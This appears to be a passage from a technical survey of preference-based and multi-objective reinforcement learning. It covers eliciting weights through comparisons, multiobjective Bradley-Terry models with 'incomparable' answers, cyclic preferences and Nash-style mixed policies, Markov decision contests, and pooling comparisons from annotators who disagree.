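This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the differences between the vectors as inputs and the weights as coefficients. For example, suppose Fast has the value (10, 1), Moderate (5, 5) and Cautious (2, 9), and she prefers Fast to Cautious in 6 of 10 answers and Moderate to Cautious in 4 of 10. Then 8w₁ − 8w₂ = ln(6/4) and 3w₁ − 4w₂ = ln(4/6), so w₁ is 0.61 and w₂ is 0.56. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, which makes Fast the best policy. The size of the weights before rescaling reflects how consistent her answers are.

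A weighted sum can never select Moderate. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) therefore assumes only that utility rises with every objective. It models utility with a Gaussian process, which gives each possible vector an estimated utility and a margin of error and revises both after every answer. The method next shows the option with the highest expected improvement over the best so far. The model starts from a sum with equal weights, which helps it find promising options early. The method drops this starting point after a few questions, because keeping it eventually hurt the results in simulations. It also adds imaginary comparisons, in which every real option loses to one with the highest score on each objective and beats one with the lowest.

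Zintgraf and colleagues compared several ways of asking people for their preferences. With pairwise questions, the person compares the winner of each comparison with a new option; with ranking, they insert each new option into an ordered list; and with clustering, they pick a favourite and sort the rest into groups. In simulations with five objectives, the learner found better options with ranking and clustering than with pairwise questions, and found them sooner. Part of this advantage may come from the simulation, which drew new random errors for the whole list at every step and so gave the learner fresh judgments of old options. A real person adding an option to a list usually leaves the others where they are.

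Real people did about equally well with pairwise, ranking and clustering questions. In an online study with 50 responses, participants chose among job offers that differed in salary, days at home and length of probation, following a written description of somebody's priorities. In one minute they answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 of either other kind. Ranking was the most popular kind and clustering the least.

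Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also preferred ranking. They chose among 75 traffic-control settings, judged on 11 objectives such as delays and queue lengths in different directions. With ranking, both chose the same setting, after 8 and 12 questions, whereas with pairwise questions they needed 22 and 20 and chose different settings. With only two experts, these differences could be due to chance.

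In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove a limit on the number of questions when the utility is a weighted sum. The learner knows the transition probabilities and the rewards. The person compares two policies and calls them indistinguishable if their values, under her weights, differ by at most a small ε.

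The learner first estimates how many times better one policy is than another. Suppose the owner prefers Fast to Cautious. The learner can ask whether she would rather have Fast on 75 percent of days, with the robot in its depot on the others, or Cautious every day. If the break-even share is 90 percent, then 0.9(10w₁ + w₂) = 2w₁ + 9w₂, and the rescaled weights are 0.54 and 0.46. Each question halves the range that contains the break-even share, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. With *k* objectives, *k* − 1 such ratios are enough. The number of questions therefore grows slightly faster than the number of objectives, and with the logarithm of 1/ε.

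This works only if the policies differ enough. If two policies have nearly the same value, the person calls them indistinguishable, and her answer gives almost no information about the objective on which they differ. Shao and colleagues therefore look for policies whose value vectors point in clearly different directions. They also assume that she always answers correctly when the difference is larger than ε, although a single wrong answer can make this kind of search continue in the wrong half of the range.

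A person can hardly judge a policy from a table of action probabilities, so Shao and colleagues convert each policy into at most *k* + 1 trajectories, each with a probability, chosen so that their average return equals the policy's value. For a trip to the airport, the person might compare a subway that always takes an hour with a road that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise.

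In a large task, training policies for trade-offs the person would never choose wastes a lot of computation. In *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Guo (2024) use her comparisons of policies to decide which ones to train further. They start with evenly spread weights and wait until the policies are reasonably good before asking her anything, because comparing barely trained policies can mislead her. Then they repeatedly ask her to compare two policies, fit a Gaussian process to her answers to estimate each policy's utility, and shift the weights toward those of the policies with the highest estimates.

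On simulated robots and a small power network, after 40 questions, this method came at least as close to the person's target as conventional methods that ignored her preferences. But the target was always a very good score on one favoured objective, which she could have named without answering any questions. A person who wants a particular balance between objectives would be a harder test.

### One comparison per objective

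If the objectives have no rewards yet, the engineer can ask the owner about each one separately. The owner says which of two runs was more punctual and which was safer, and the learner fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward to each set of answers.

Such labels are useful for language models because a single overall label can hide a conflict. Refusing to explain how to pick a lock may be less harmful than explaining it, but also less helpful. According to Drago and colleagues, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer with a separate reward for each can maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and can change the limit without collecting new labels. Drago and colleagues also list work that collects feedback on different categories of error, and work that combines ratings of several attributes with preferences,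 such as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025).

Separate labels show where objectives conflict, but not how much each one matters. Suppose the owner calls a run that arrives ten minutes earlier "more punctual" in 95 percent of answers. She calls a run with one fewer bump "safer" in only 70 percent, because bumps are hard to see on the recordings. The fitted rewards are ln 19, or 2.94, for arriving ten minutes earlier and ln(7/3), or 0.85, for avoiding a bump. Adding them with equal weights would make ten minutes worth about three and a half bumps, although she has never compared the two. The scale of each reward depends on how consistently she answers, which may have little to do with how much she cares about that objective.

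Different people can also judge different objectives. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handling objects. Ordinary operators can tell whether it placed an object correctly, but judging the stability of its grip or its long-term wear takes an expert. The system fits a separate reward model to each "teacher's" comparisons, then trains a set of policies that weigh the teachers differently, so that the people involved can choose among them. An objective here is whatever one teacher prefers, which may already be a mixture of several criteria. On four simulated control tasks, LEMUR came closer than the competing methods to policies trained on the true rewards, on both objectives at once.

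The main version of LEMUR requires more from teachers than plain comparisons. Each teacher answers under weights that vary a little around her own, and the algorithm takes her own weights as an input. Simulated teachers have such weights by construction, but a human operator would have to state them for reward components that nobody has written down. Adikari and colleagues also tried an ordinary reward model for each teacher, which doesn't depend on weights. It still led to effective compromises, so the extra requirement may be unnecessary.

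### Comparisons under stated weights

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mu, Luan and Jia, combines the two kinds of question. The learner shows two segments together with a set of weights, and the person says which segment is better if, say, punctuality counts for 70 percent and safety for 30. With R for the vector of discounted sums of the learned rewards, the model is

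P(A beats B, given *w*) = logistic(*w* · (R(A) − R(B))).

The formula is the same as for learning weights, but the weights are given and the learner fits the rewards. Suppose A scores 2 higher than B on punctuality and 1 lower on safety. The model predicts that A will win 88 percent of comparisons if only punctuality counts, 27 percent if only safety counts, and 62 percent if both count equally.

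Answers under mixed weights can put the objectives on a common scale. For example, suppose the separate rewards for saving ten minutes and avoiding a bump predict that, under equal weights, a run that finishes ten minutes earlier but has one more bump will win 74 percent of comparisons. If the owner splits her answers evenly, the learner has to bring the two rewards closer together.

Mu, Luan and Jia prove that if the learned reward reproduces every answer, maximising it under any weights yields the best policy for those weights. Going through all possible weights then produces the whole Pareto front if the front is convex, meaning that it has no policies like Moderate, which no weights select. To find such policies too, Mu, Luan and Jia compare every pair of candidate policies once per objective, with all the weight on that objective. This tests dominance directly but is practical only for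 a short list of candidates.

The proofs assume that a trajectory represents the policy that produced it, which is valid only when outcomes are certain. They also require long segments. If the discount factor is 0.99, no weighted reward exceeds 1 in magnitude, and the returns of any two segments differ by at least 0.1, the published bound requires segments of 757 steps. The experiments used 3 to 10 steps, although in one task six steps were a complete episode.

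Mu, Luan and Jia tested the method on five simulated tasks against a baseline that learned from the true rewards. They measured the average utility over random weights and the hypervolume, which is the size of the region that the policies dominate.

| Task | Average utility compared with the baseline | Hypervolume compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting fruit with six nutrients | about equal | better |
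| Gathering gold and gems | close | worse |
| Storing energy | better | about equal |
| Driving on a highway | better | better |

On the fifth task, a submarine's search for treasure, average utility was about equal.

A program gave all the answers by computing the weighted sum of the true rewards for each segment. The answers therefore contained no information the baseline lacked, and the better results probably came from a reward that was easier to learn from. On the highway, the baseline improved at first and then got much worse for a while. Mu, Luan and Jia suggest that the baseline had learned to drive fast and neglect safety, while learning from comparisons kept the objectives in better balance.

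Using a scripted teacher also avoids the hardest part of the question. To say which run is better when punctuality counts for 70 percent, a person first has to know what one unit of punctuality is and how many units separate the runs. Drago and colleagues object that such questions require her to quantify utilities, which comparisons should spare her from doing. Each round also required 3,000 answers, one for each of 300 pairs under each of ten sets of weights. At the pace of the people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues, one round would take between two and a half and four hours.

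The trained policy can follow new weights without retraining. The manager of an energy store can put more weight on cost when electricity is expensive, and a driver can put more on safety in bad weather.

### Overall comparisons with hidden weights

A person who says only which run is better may be weighing several objectives. According to Drago and colleagues, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) assume that she combines the objectives with unknown weights. The learner then has to infer both the weights and the rewards.

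Comparisons of which run is better overall cannot, on their own, separate the weights from the rewards for each objective. If both weights are 0.5 and the runs' rewards differ by (2, −1), the difference in overall utility is 0.5, the same as if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the rewards differ by (1.25, −2.5). In general, the learner can multiply an objective's reward by any positive number and divide its weight by the same number without changing any predictions. It could even give all the objectives the same reward, equal to the weighted sum.

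The answers therefore determine only the combined reward. Splitting it into separate objectives requires other information, such as which features of a run belong to which objective, and even then the learner cannot distinguish an objective's weight from its unit. The combined reward is enough to choose a policy for this person as long as her priorities stay the same. If she later cares more about safety, the learner has no separate safety reward to weight more heavily.

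### Four possible answers

Drago and colleagues let the person choose among four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The person doesn't have to state weights or judge each objective separately. Drago and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted more strongly. In another experiment, people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to decide. A refusal to choose can therefore be informative, but someone may also refuse because the recording is unclear, and both refusals get the same label.

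The model, called multiobjective Bradley-Terry, starts from the vector of utility differences between the trajectories. It gives each answer a score:

- "first is better": half the sum of the differences
- "second is better": minus half the sum
- "equally good": a constant, the indifference score
- "incomparable": the conflict sensitivity times the spread, plus a baseline

The spread is the square root of the sum of each difference's squared distance from the average difference. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores.

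This example uses an indifference score of 0.1, a conflict sensitivity of 0.5 and a baseline of 0. If the first run is better by 2 on punctuality and worse by 1 on safety, the average difference is 0.5 and the spread is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.12. The scores are 0.5 for "first is better", −0.5 for "second is better", 0.1 for "indifferent" and 1.06 for "incomparable", so "incomparable" is the most likely answer. If the first run is better by 2 on one objective and by 1 on the other, the scores are 1.5, −1.5, 0.1 and 0.35, and "first is better" is the most likely answer.

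| Utility differences | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 26% | 10% | 18% | 46% |
| (2, 1) | 62% | 3% | 15% | 20% |
| (0, 0) | 24% | 24% | 27% | 24% |

The spread measures how unequal the differences are, even when all of them favour the same run. If the conflict sensitivity is too high, the model can make "incomparable" more likely than "first is better" even when the first run is better on one objective and equal on the rest. With two objectives, a sensitivity below 0.71 prevents this. With three, the sensitivity must be below 0.61 to prevent it, but also above 0.31, because lower values fail to make "incomparable" the most likely answer in some strong conflicts. With four or more objectives, no value meets both requirements.

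### Why no suitable model has a convex loss

In an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, the loss for an answer (the negative logarithm of its probability) is convex in the utility difference, so any local minimum is also a global one. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no reasonable model of the four answers has a convex loss.

For pairs whose differences are (*x*, −*x*), the loss of "incomparable" in the example model is 0.56 at *x* = −2, 1.41 at *x* = 0 and 0.56 at *x* = 2. The loss is not convex, because it is higher at the midpoint than at either end.

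Changing the formula does not help. Any suitable model should make "equally good" the most likely answer at *x* = 0, and "incomparable" the most likely when *x* is very large in either direction. The four losses of such a model cannot all be convex. The proof is by contradiction and uses the fact that a convex function that levels off at both ends of a line must be constant.

1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability is above 1/4 and its loss levels off. Its probability must therefore be a constant *p* along the whole line. At *x* = 0 "equally good" is likelier still, so *p* is below 1/2.
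2. If the probability of "equally good" approached a positive number at either end, convexity would keep it from being higher in the middle than at that end. But it has to be above *p* in the middle and below *p* at the ends, so it must fall to zero at both ends.
3. The other two answers then share the remaining 1 − *p* at each end. This is more than 1/2, and each must stay below *p*, so neither falls to zero. Their losses also level off, and their probabilities are constant.
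4. If three of the four probabilities are constant, the last one is too. "Equally good" would then have probability zero everywhere, even at *x* = 0, where it should be likeliest.

An "incomparable" answer shows that the objectives conflict, but not which objective favours which run. A learner that guesses this wrongly for some pairs can get stuck at a fit that no small change improves. If it finds the best fit, the error in its predicted answer probabilities has a bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. If the fit is only locally best, the bound has an extra term proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers, and more data does not reduce this term. With two objectives and a fixed number of features, Drago and colleagues can find the best fit by solving a manageable number of convex problems. They leave open whether an efficient method exists for three objectives.

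### What the four answers reveal

Even a perfect fit does not fully determine the objectives, because the answers to the comparisons depend only on the sum and the spread of the differences. With two objectives, swapping them changes neither, so the learner cannot tell which is which. An engineer can usually tell them apart by looking at the two rewards.

The learner also cannot tell how strong the conflict is. Differences of (2, −1) with a sensitivity of 0.5 lead to exactly the same answers as differences of (1.25, −0.25) with a sensitivity of 1. Drago and colleagues therefore fix the sensitivity in advance and recommend a value at least as high as the true one. If the learner assumes twice the true sensitivity, the conflict it learns is half as strong as the real one. Putting all the weight on its first objective then amounts to true weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The resulting policies are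 still good, but the learner misses those that suit a person with more extreme priorities. Assuming half the true sensitivity is more dangerous, because putting all the weight on one learned objective could then amount to true weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and the robot would work against the second objective.

With three or more objectives, the learner cannot rule out rotations that keep the sum and the spread the same. For example, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) both have a sum of 3 and a spread of 2.45, but the first means a trajectory is better on one objective and equal on the others, while the second means it is worse on that objective and better on the other two. If the learner applies the same rotation to every trajectory, all its predictions stay correct, but a policy that maximises the first learned objective would lower the true first objective.

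Some policies remain safe to use despite this:

- The policy that is best under equal weights on the learned rewards is also best under equal weights on the true ones, for any number of objectives.
- With two objectives and a sensitivity that is not too low, every policy that is best under some weights on the learned rewards is best under some weights on the true ones.
- With three objectives, the same assumption about sensitivity guarantees Pareto optimality for weights close enough to equal. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are close enough, but 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are not.
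- With three objectives and weights farther from equal, another policy may be better on every objective. Its advantage cannot exceed a quarter of the widest range of any objective on all three at once.

A learner can find the equal-weights policy even if it discards every "incomparable" answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, because the model reduces to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the summed utility among clear preferences. Those answers help it find policies for people who weigh the objectives differently. In the (2, −1) case, 26 out of every 36 clear answers favour the first run, or about 73 percent, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a total difference of 1.

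Drago and colleagues illustrate the effect of rotations on a five-by-five grid. A simulated expert, whose answers followed the model, compared 5,000 pairs of 20-step trajectories. The learner was given the true conflict sensitivity. With two objectives, reaching a target in one corner and staying near the top row, it recovered both rewards well, apart from added constants. With a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two learned rewards. The learned reward for the top row also became positive at the target, which is in the bottom row.

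Asking the owner a few questions about single objectives could resolve this ambiguity. If she says which of two runs was better on the first objective alone, her answer distinguishes (3, 0, 0) from (−1, 2, 2). She still doesn't have to state any weights.

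## Preferences that run in a circle

Turning numeric objectives into comparisons is simpler than recovering objectives from comparisons, because Pareto dominance or a scalarization function can compare trajectories without asking a person. As Weng points out, methods for preference-based problems then apply to multiobjective ones. But the resulting preferences between policies can form a cycle, in which every policy loses to another.

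### From objectives back to comparisons

To rank policies, Weng uses probabilistic dominance. Policy P is at least as good as policy Q when

probability(P's run is at least as good as Q's) ≥ probability(Q's run is at least as good as P's).

This rule favoured the dangerous delivery policy because, unlike expected utility, it ignores how much better one run is than another. Weng considers it suitable for competitions and for decisions that an agent faces only a few times, where an average is a poor predictor of what will happen. The case for using it in competitions is stronger, because a curved utility function can already express caution about a single decision.

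The rule's benefit is clearest in the car race from *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016), where a car that drives too fast may leave the track and be eliminated. Any finish is better than elimination, and a faster finish is better than a slower one. A conventional learner needs a numeric penalty for elimination, and how it drives depends heavily on the size of that penalty.

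| Driver | Eliminated | Average finishing time | Races won by the dominance driver | Races lost by the dominance driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for probabilistic dominance | 41% | 5.3 | | |
| Penalty of 10 | 48% | 4.3 | 37% | 36% |
| Penalty of 25 | 31% | 7.1 | 48% | 34% |
| Penalty of 40 | 26% | 9.1 | 54% | 34% |

The driver with a penalty of 10 did about as well as the dominance driver, so the rule's advantage here is that nobody has to find the right penalty.

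When the rule compares trajectories by Pareto dominance, it treats incomparable runs as equally good. This has odd consequences, though Weng calls it a minor issue. A policy that always produces the rushed run ties with one that always produces the careful run, and the two still tie if the careful run improves slightly. If 99 percent of pairs are incomparable, the remaining 1 percent determine the ranking.

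### How several objectives make a cycle

Suppose three delivery runs have these scores, and the designer prefers whichever run is better on at least two of the three objectives.

| Run | Punctuality | Safety | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose option A beats B on punctuality and energy, B beats C on punctuality and safety, and C beats A on safety and energy. Someone who prefers whichever option wins on more features will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth May observed in 1954 that preferences based on several features often form cycles like this. Cyclic preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function can represent them.

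Preferences between policies can also form a cycle even when preferences between trajectories do not. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate this with three dice, where a higher roll is always better. Die A has a 4 on five faces and a 1 on the sixth. Die B has a 3 on five faces and a 6 on the sixth. Die C has a 2 on three faces and a 5 on the other three. A beats B with probability 25/36, B beats C with probability 21/36, and C beats A with probability 21/36. The average roll is 3.5 for all three dice, so ranking them by expected value would produce a tie.

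### Telling a cycle from noise

Suppose the designer compares each pair of the three runs ten times and chooses A over B, B over C and C over A eight times each. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three runs the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and its own unconstrained score for each option, the fit ranks options by Borda score, the average share of comparisons an option wins. Each run here has a Borda score of 50 percent, so the fitted reward is the same as if she had no preferences among the runs.

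If she had compared A and B 20 times instead of 10, with the same proportions, the fit would put A 0.24 above C and 0.49 above B. The ranking would come entirely from how often she compared each pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a fitted reward depends on which options people compared, while a model that predicts each pair separately essentially does not.

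Such a model can also reveal the cycle. It predicts 80 percent for each pair and has an average loss of 0.50 per answer, while the fitted reward has a loss of 0.69, no better than a coin toss.

However, noise produces cycles too. For the three segments that illustrated the Bradley-Terry fit, one answer per pair would form a cycle 14 percent of the time, although the underlying rewards are perfectly ordered. But these accidental cycles run in both directions equally often, because under any Bradley-Terry rewards

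P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C).

Suppose the designer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80 percent of the time. Asking once about each pair would then produce that cycle 51 percent of the time and the reverse cycle less than 1 percent of the time. So an engineer can check for a circular preference by asking about all three pairs repeatedly and counting the cycles in each direction.

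A clear imbalance rules out the Bradley-Terry model but does not prove that the preferences are cyclic, since a different link function can also cause an imbalance. The preferences are cyclic only if all three majorities are real, so the evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest pair. If someone has firm preferences on two pairs and none on the third, there is still a 5.5 percent chance that they will choose a given option in at least 8 of 10 answers on the third pair. The chance falls to 0.6 percent for at least 16 of 20 answers. An engineer who finds a cycle by searching through many triples should also confirm it with new answers, because some triples will look cyclic by chance.

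Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long studied whether individuals have cyclic preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites two studies as having observed them in human data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that averaging several people's answers can also produce a cycle, even when each person is consistent.

### Voting rules and mixed policies

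One response to cycles is to assume that they do not occur, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Another is to use a voting rule. Copeland's rule ranks options by how many other options they beat, and Borda's rule ranks them by their average share of wins. The three delivery runs tie under both rules.

For the dice, Copeland's rule gives another tie, but Borda's rule puts A first with 56 percent, ahead of C with 50 and B with 44, even though C usually beats A. The result also depends on which other options are included. Adding two more copies of die C would put B first, because B does well against C and A does badly. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, so this weakness matters for rewards fitted to their responses.

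A third remedy is to choose at random. Let the robot do run A with probability *a*, run B with probability *b* and run C with probability *c*, and score 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its average score is then

- *c* − *b* against a robot that always does A;
- *a* − *c* against a robot that always does B;
- *b* − *a* against a robot that always does C.

These are all nonnegative only if *c* ≥ *b* ≥ *a* ≥ *c*, so each probability must be one third. This mixture ties with every alternative, whereas any single run always loses to one of the others.

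Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists for any finite set of options. It applies to a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the one with the better run wins a point from the other. By the theorem, this game has a value, which is an average score that one player can guarantee and the other can keep them from exceeding. Both players have the same options, so the value is 0, and some mixture never loses on average, whatever the opponent chooses.

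In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the dice, the margins are 14/36 for A over B and 6/36 for each of the other pairs, so the mixture is 3/13 A, 3/13 B and 7/13 C. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies do not affect such mixtures, and that an option that beats every other option gets all the probability.

### Finding the mixture

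A decision process may have far too many policies to write down the whole game. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, avoid this by adding policies one at a time. They describe preferences by a function φ, where φ(*x*, *y*) is the strength with which a person prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y*, and φ(*y*, *x*) = −φ(*x*, *y*). If φ is a difference in utility, policies are ranked by expected utility. If it is only 1, 0 or −1, they are ranked by probabilistic dominance. The algorithm is a loop:

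1. Start with a list of one policy.
2. Find a mixture of the listed policies that no listed policy beats.
3. Give each outcome a reward equal to its average φ against the outcomes of that mixture. Solve the resulting ordinary decision process to find the policy that beats the mixture by the most.
4. If even this policy does not beat the mixture, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

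In the dice example, if the list starts with B, the loop adds A, which beats B, and then C, which beats A. The next mixture is 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13, and the loop ends.

The method has to store every policy in the mixture and know the transition probabilities. The 2016 paper by Gilbert and colleagues removes both requirements. Its learner records only how often each outcome has occurred and learns by trial and error to do well against that record. In the dice problem, the frequencies of the three dice moved around the best mixture in shrinking triangles.

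Allowing random choices can also make the computation easier. In *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) prove that finding the best plan in a decision tree is NP-hard without randomisation but takes polynomial time with it.

Munos and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They trained a preference model that takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats, while penalising policies that moved too far from the original model. During training, the current policy wrote one response and an opponent, such as a blend of the current and original policies, wrote the other. The reward was the estimated probability that the current policy's response would win. They tested the method on summarising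 text, with another language model as the judge.

One advantage of the unbeaten mixture is that it changes little when preferences shift slightly. Suppose B beats C and C beats A, each in 67 percent of answers. If A beats B in 66 percent, a fitted reward ranks B first, and a policy that only maximises this reward always chooses B. If A beats B in 68 percent, the policy always chooses A. In the unbeaten mixture, the same shift raises the probability of C from 32 to 35 percent. Munos and colleagues give a similar example.

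In later work, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* has the game's players move in turn, and *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains each policy against several opponents instead of one. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces the game with a weighted graph of comparisons, which can also represent cycles.

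### Markov decision contests

These methods compare single responses or runs of limited length. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, by Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, deals with tasks that may never end. Their model, the Markov decision contest, replaces the reward function with a preference margin M, which measures how strongly one state-action pair is preferred to another. Swapping the two pairs reverses the sign of M. An ordinary reward function is the special case in which every margin is the difference between the two pairs' rewards.

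Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The contest between two policies in effect picks a random moment from each and averages the margin between them. A policy is optimal if its average margin is at least zero against every other policy.

A policy that remembers its whole history has no advantage here. The average margin depends only on the shares x, and a policy without memory can reproduce any shares that a policy with memory can achieve. It takes each action in a state with probability

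x(s, a) / (total share of time spent in s).

For example, suppose the robot chooses among routes A, B and C at the depot. The preferences among the routes form a cycle with equal margins, and the robot should spend a third of its time on each. If route A takes two steps and the others take one, the robot should choose A with probability 1/5 and B and C with probability 2/5 each.

#### The linear program

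The obvious way to solve the contest is to treat it as a game between all deterministic policies, but with 100 states and 3 actions there are 3¹⁰⁰ of them. Colaço Carr and colleagues work with the shares instead. The shares must be non-negative, add up to 1 and balance, so that the robot enters each state as often as it is there. The program then looks for shares x, a number h(s) for each state and the largest κ such that, for every state s and action a,

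(average margin of x over (s, a)) + (expected h of the next state) − h(s) ≥ κ.

Averaging the inequality over a rival's own shares shows why this covers every rival. In the long run, the average of h is the same before and after a step, so the two h terms cancel, leaving x with an average margin of at least κ over the rival. By linear programming duality, the largest κ found this way is the true worst-case margin, which is 0 for an optimal policy.

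With 100 states and 3 actions, the program has only 401 variables and 701 constraints. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it can be solved in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, even though the contest allows more general preferences.

#### An algorithm for larger problems

Even this program is too large for many tasks, so Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions. In each round, it scores every action by how much the action and its consequences would gain over random moments of the current policy, then raises the probabilities of high-scoring actions and lowers the others. The policies may keep circling, so the algorithm returns a policy whose shares are the average over all rounds.

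After K rounds, no rival's average margin over this policy exceeds

4 M_max τ √(log(number of actions) / K),

where M_max is the largest margin and τ is larger when policies take longer to settle into their long-run shares. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. With three actions, M_max = 1 and τ = 1, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,760 rounds, and with τ = 10 it takes a hundred times as many.

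All these results assume that every deterministic policy eventually keeps revisiting the same set of states, wherever it starts. A robot that could get permanently stuck in either of two dead ends would violate this assumption. The convergence bound also assumes that policies do not cycle through states with a fixed period. A small chance of returning to the start from every state is enough to meet both conditions.

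#### The experiments

The team tested neural-network versions of the algorithm on 13 simulated control tasks with up to 2,048 steps. The baseline was Self-Play Preference Optimization, an earlier method that receives a preference only at the end of a run and spreads it evenly over the steps. In 11 tasks, the margins were ordinary reward differences. A variant that limits the size of each policy change learned significantly faster than the baseline on 7 of these tasks and significantly slower on 1. The basic version was significantly faster on 6 and significantly slower on 1.

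Only two of the 13 tasks had cyclic preferences. In one, a two-legged walker's states fell into three types. High states were preferred to fast ones, fast to stable, and stable to high, so the best policy spends a third of its time in each. In the other, a robot arm had to trace a circle with its fingertip. Both versions learned significantly faster than the earlier method on both tasks, including when they had to learn the margins from comparisons. This is encouraging, but most of the 13 tasks test the benefit of step-by-step feedback, which would exist even without cycles.

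#### The price of comparing moments

The contest requires preferences between state-action pairs, so a person must be able to compare two moments without seeing the rest of either run. The designer's two-out-of-three rule does not fit this form, because she judges punctuality only after a run ends. Adding the run's history to the state could help, but it makes the problem larger.

Comparing moments can also reverse a judgment about whole runs. Suppose one robot earns 10 points on every tenth step and nothing in between, while another earns half a point on every step. The first earns twice as much in total, but the second is ahead in 90 percent of comparisons between random moments. The margins must therefore measure how much better one moment is than another, which brings back some of the difficulty of writing numeric rewards.

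### Whether to correct a cycle

A common objection is that cyclic preferences are mistakes, and that a learner should help people correct them instead of acting on them. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little each time to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B. She would end up with B again, having paid three times.

Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that intransitivity could seem a serious barrier to automated decisions, but reply that an optimal mixture of policies always exists. Someone who holds the mixture has no reason to pay for a swap, since nothing beats it on average. However, this protects her only until the robot makes the random draw. If it draws run A, she would again prefer C, so she has to commit to the draw in advance.

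The objection is strong in the delivery designer's case. Her rule ignores the size of each difference, so a run could win by being slightly more punctual and energy-efficient even if it is much less safe. If she saw the cycle, she might well decide that some differences matter more than others and give up the rule. An engineer should therefore show her the cycle before training a robot to choose at random.

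By contrast, if the aim is to beat an opponent, the cycle among the dice is a property of the game. Nobody has made a mistake about which roll is higher, so correcting anyone's preferences would not remove the cycle.

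## Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

Most reward models are fitted to comparisons from many people, and the fit treats their answers as noisy reports from one person. If eight residents out of ten prefer one delivery route and two prefer another, the Bradley-Terry model describes a single resident who picks the worse route 20 percent of the time. That is reasonable if the two answered carelessly, but they may actually prefer the other route.

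The alternative is to give each person, or each group with similar tastes, a separate reward function. A policy then has a vector of values, one per person or group. This is an ordinary multiobjective problem, with the same kind of conflict that Drago and colleagues describe within a single person.

### How much people disagree

Published agreement rates vary widely. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared 300 pairs of responses agreed close to 80 percent of the time. In a larger dataset analysed in *Whose Gold?* (2026), two experts who judged the same pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators choosing among four labels all agreed on 39 percent of items, compared with the 6 percent expected from random guessing. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rating chatbot replies all agreed on about a quarter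 of them.

Some of this disagreement is noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68 percent of 75 cases. Two people with identical tastes who each pick the better response 80 percent of the time would also agree on 68 percent of pairs. A low agreement rate therefore doesn't show that people want different things. To find out whether they do, a researcher needs several answers from each person, but few public datasets record who gave which answer.

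### What the pooled reward measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects an answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as the person's identity, the instructions she received or the day of the week. It proves that a Bradley-Terry fit also ranks options by Borda score when hidden context affects the answers, provided that data are unlimited, each option has its own reward and all pairs are compared equally often.

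Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit the gradient is zero, which means that each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

share of wins of *y* = average over the other options *z* of logistic(r(*y*) − r(*z*)).

An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted share, so the options rank in the same order by reward as by actual share.

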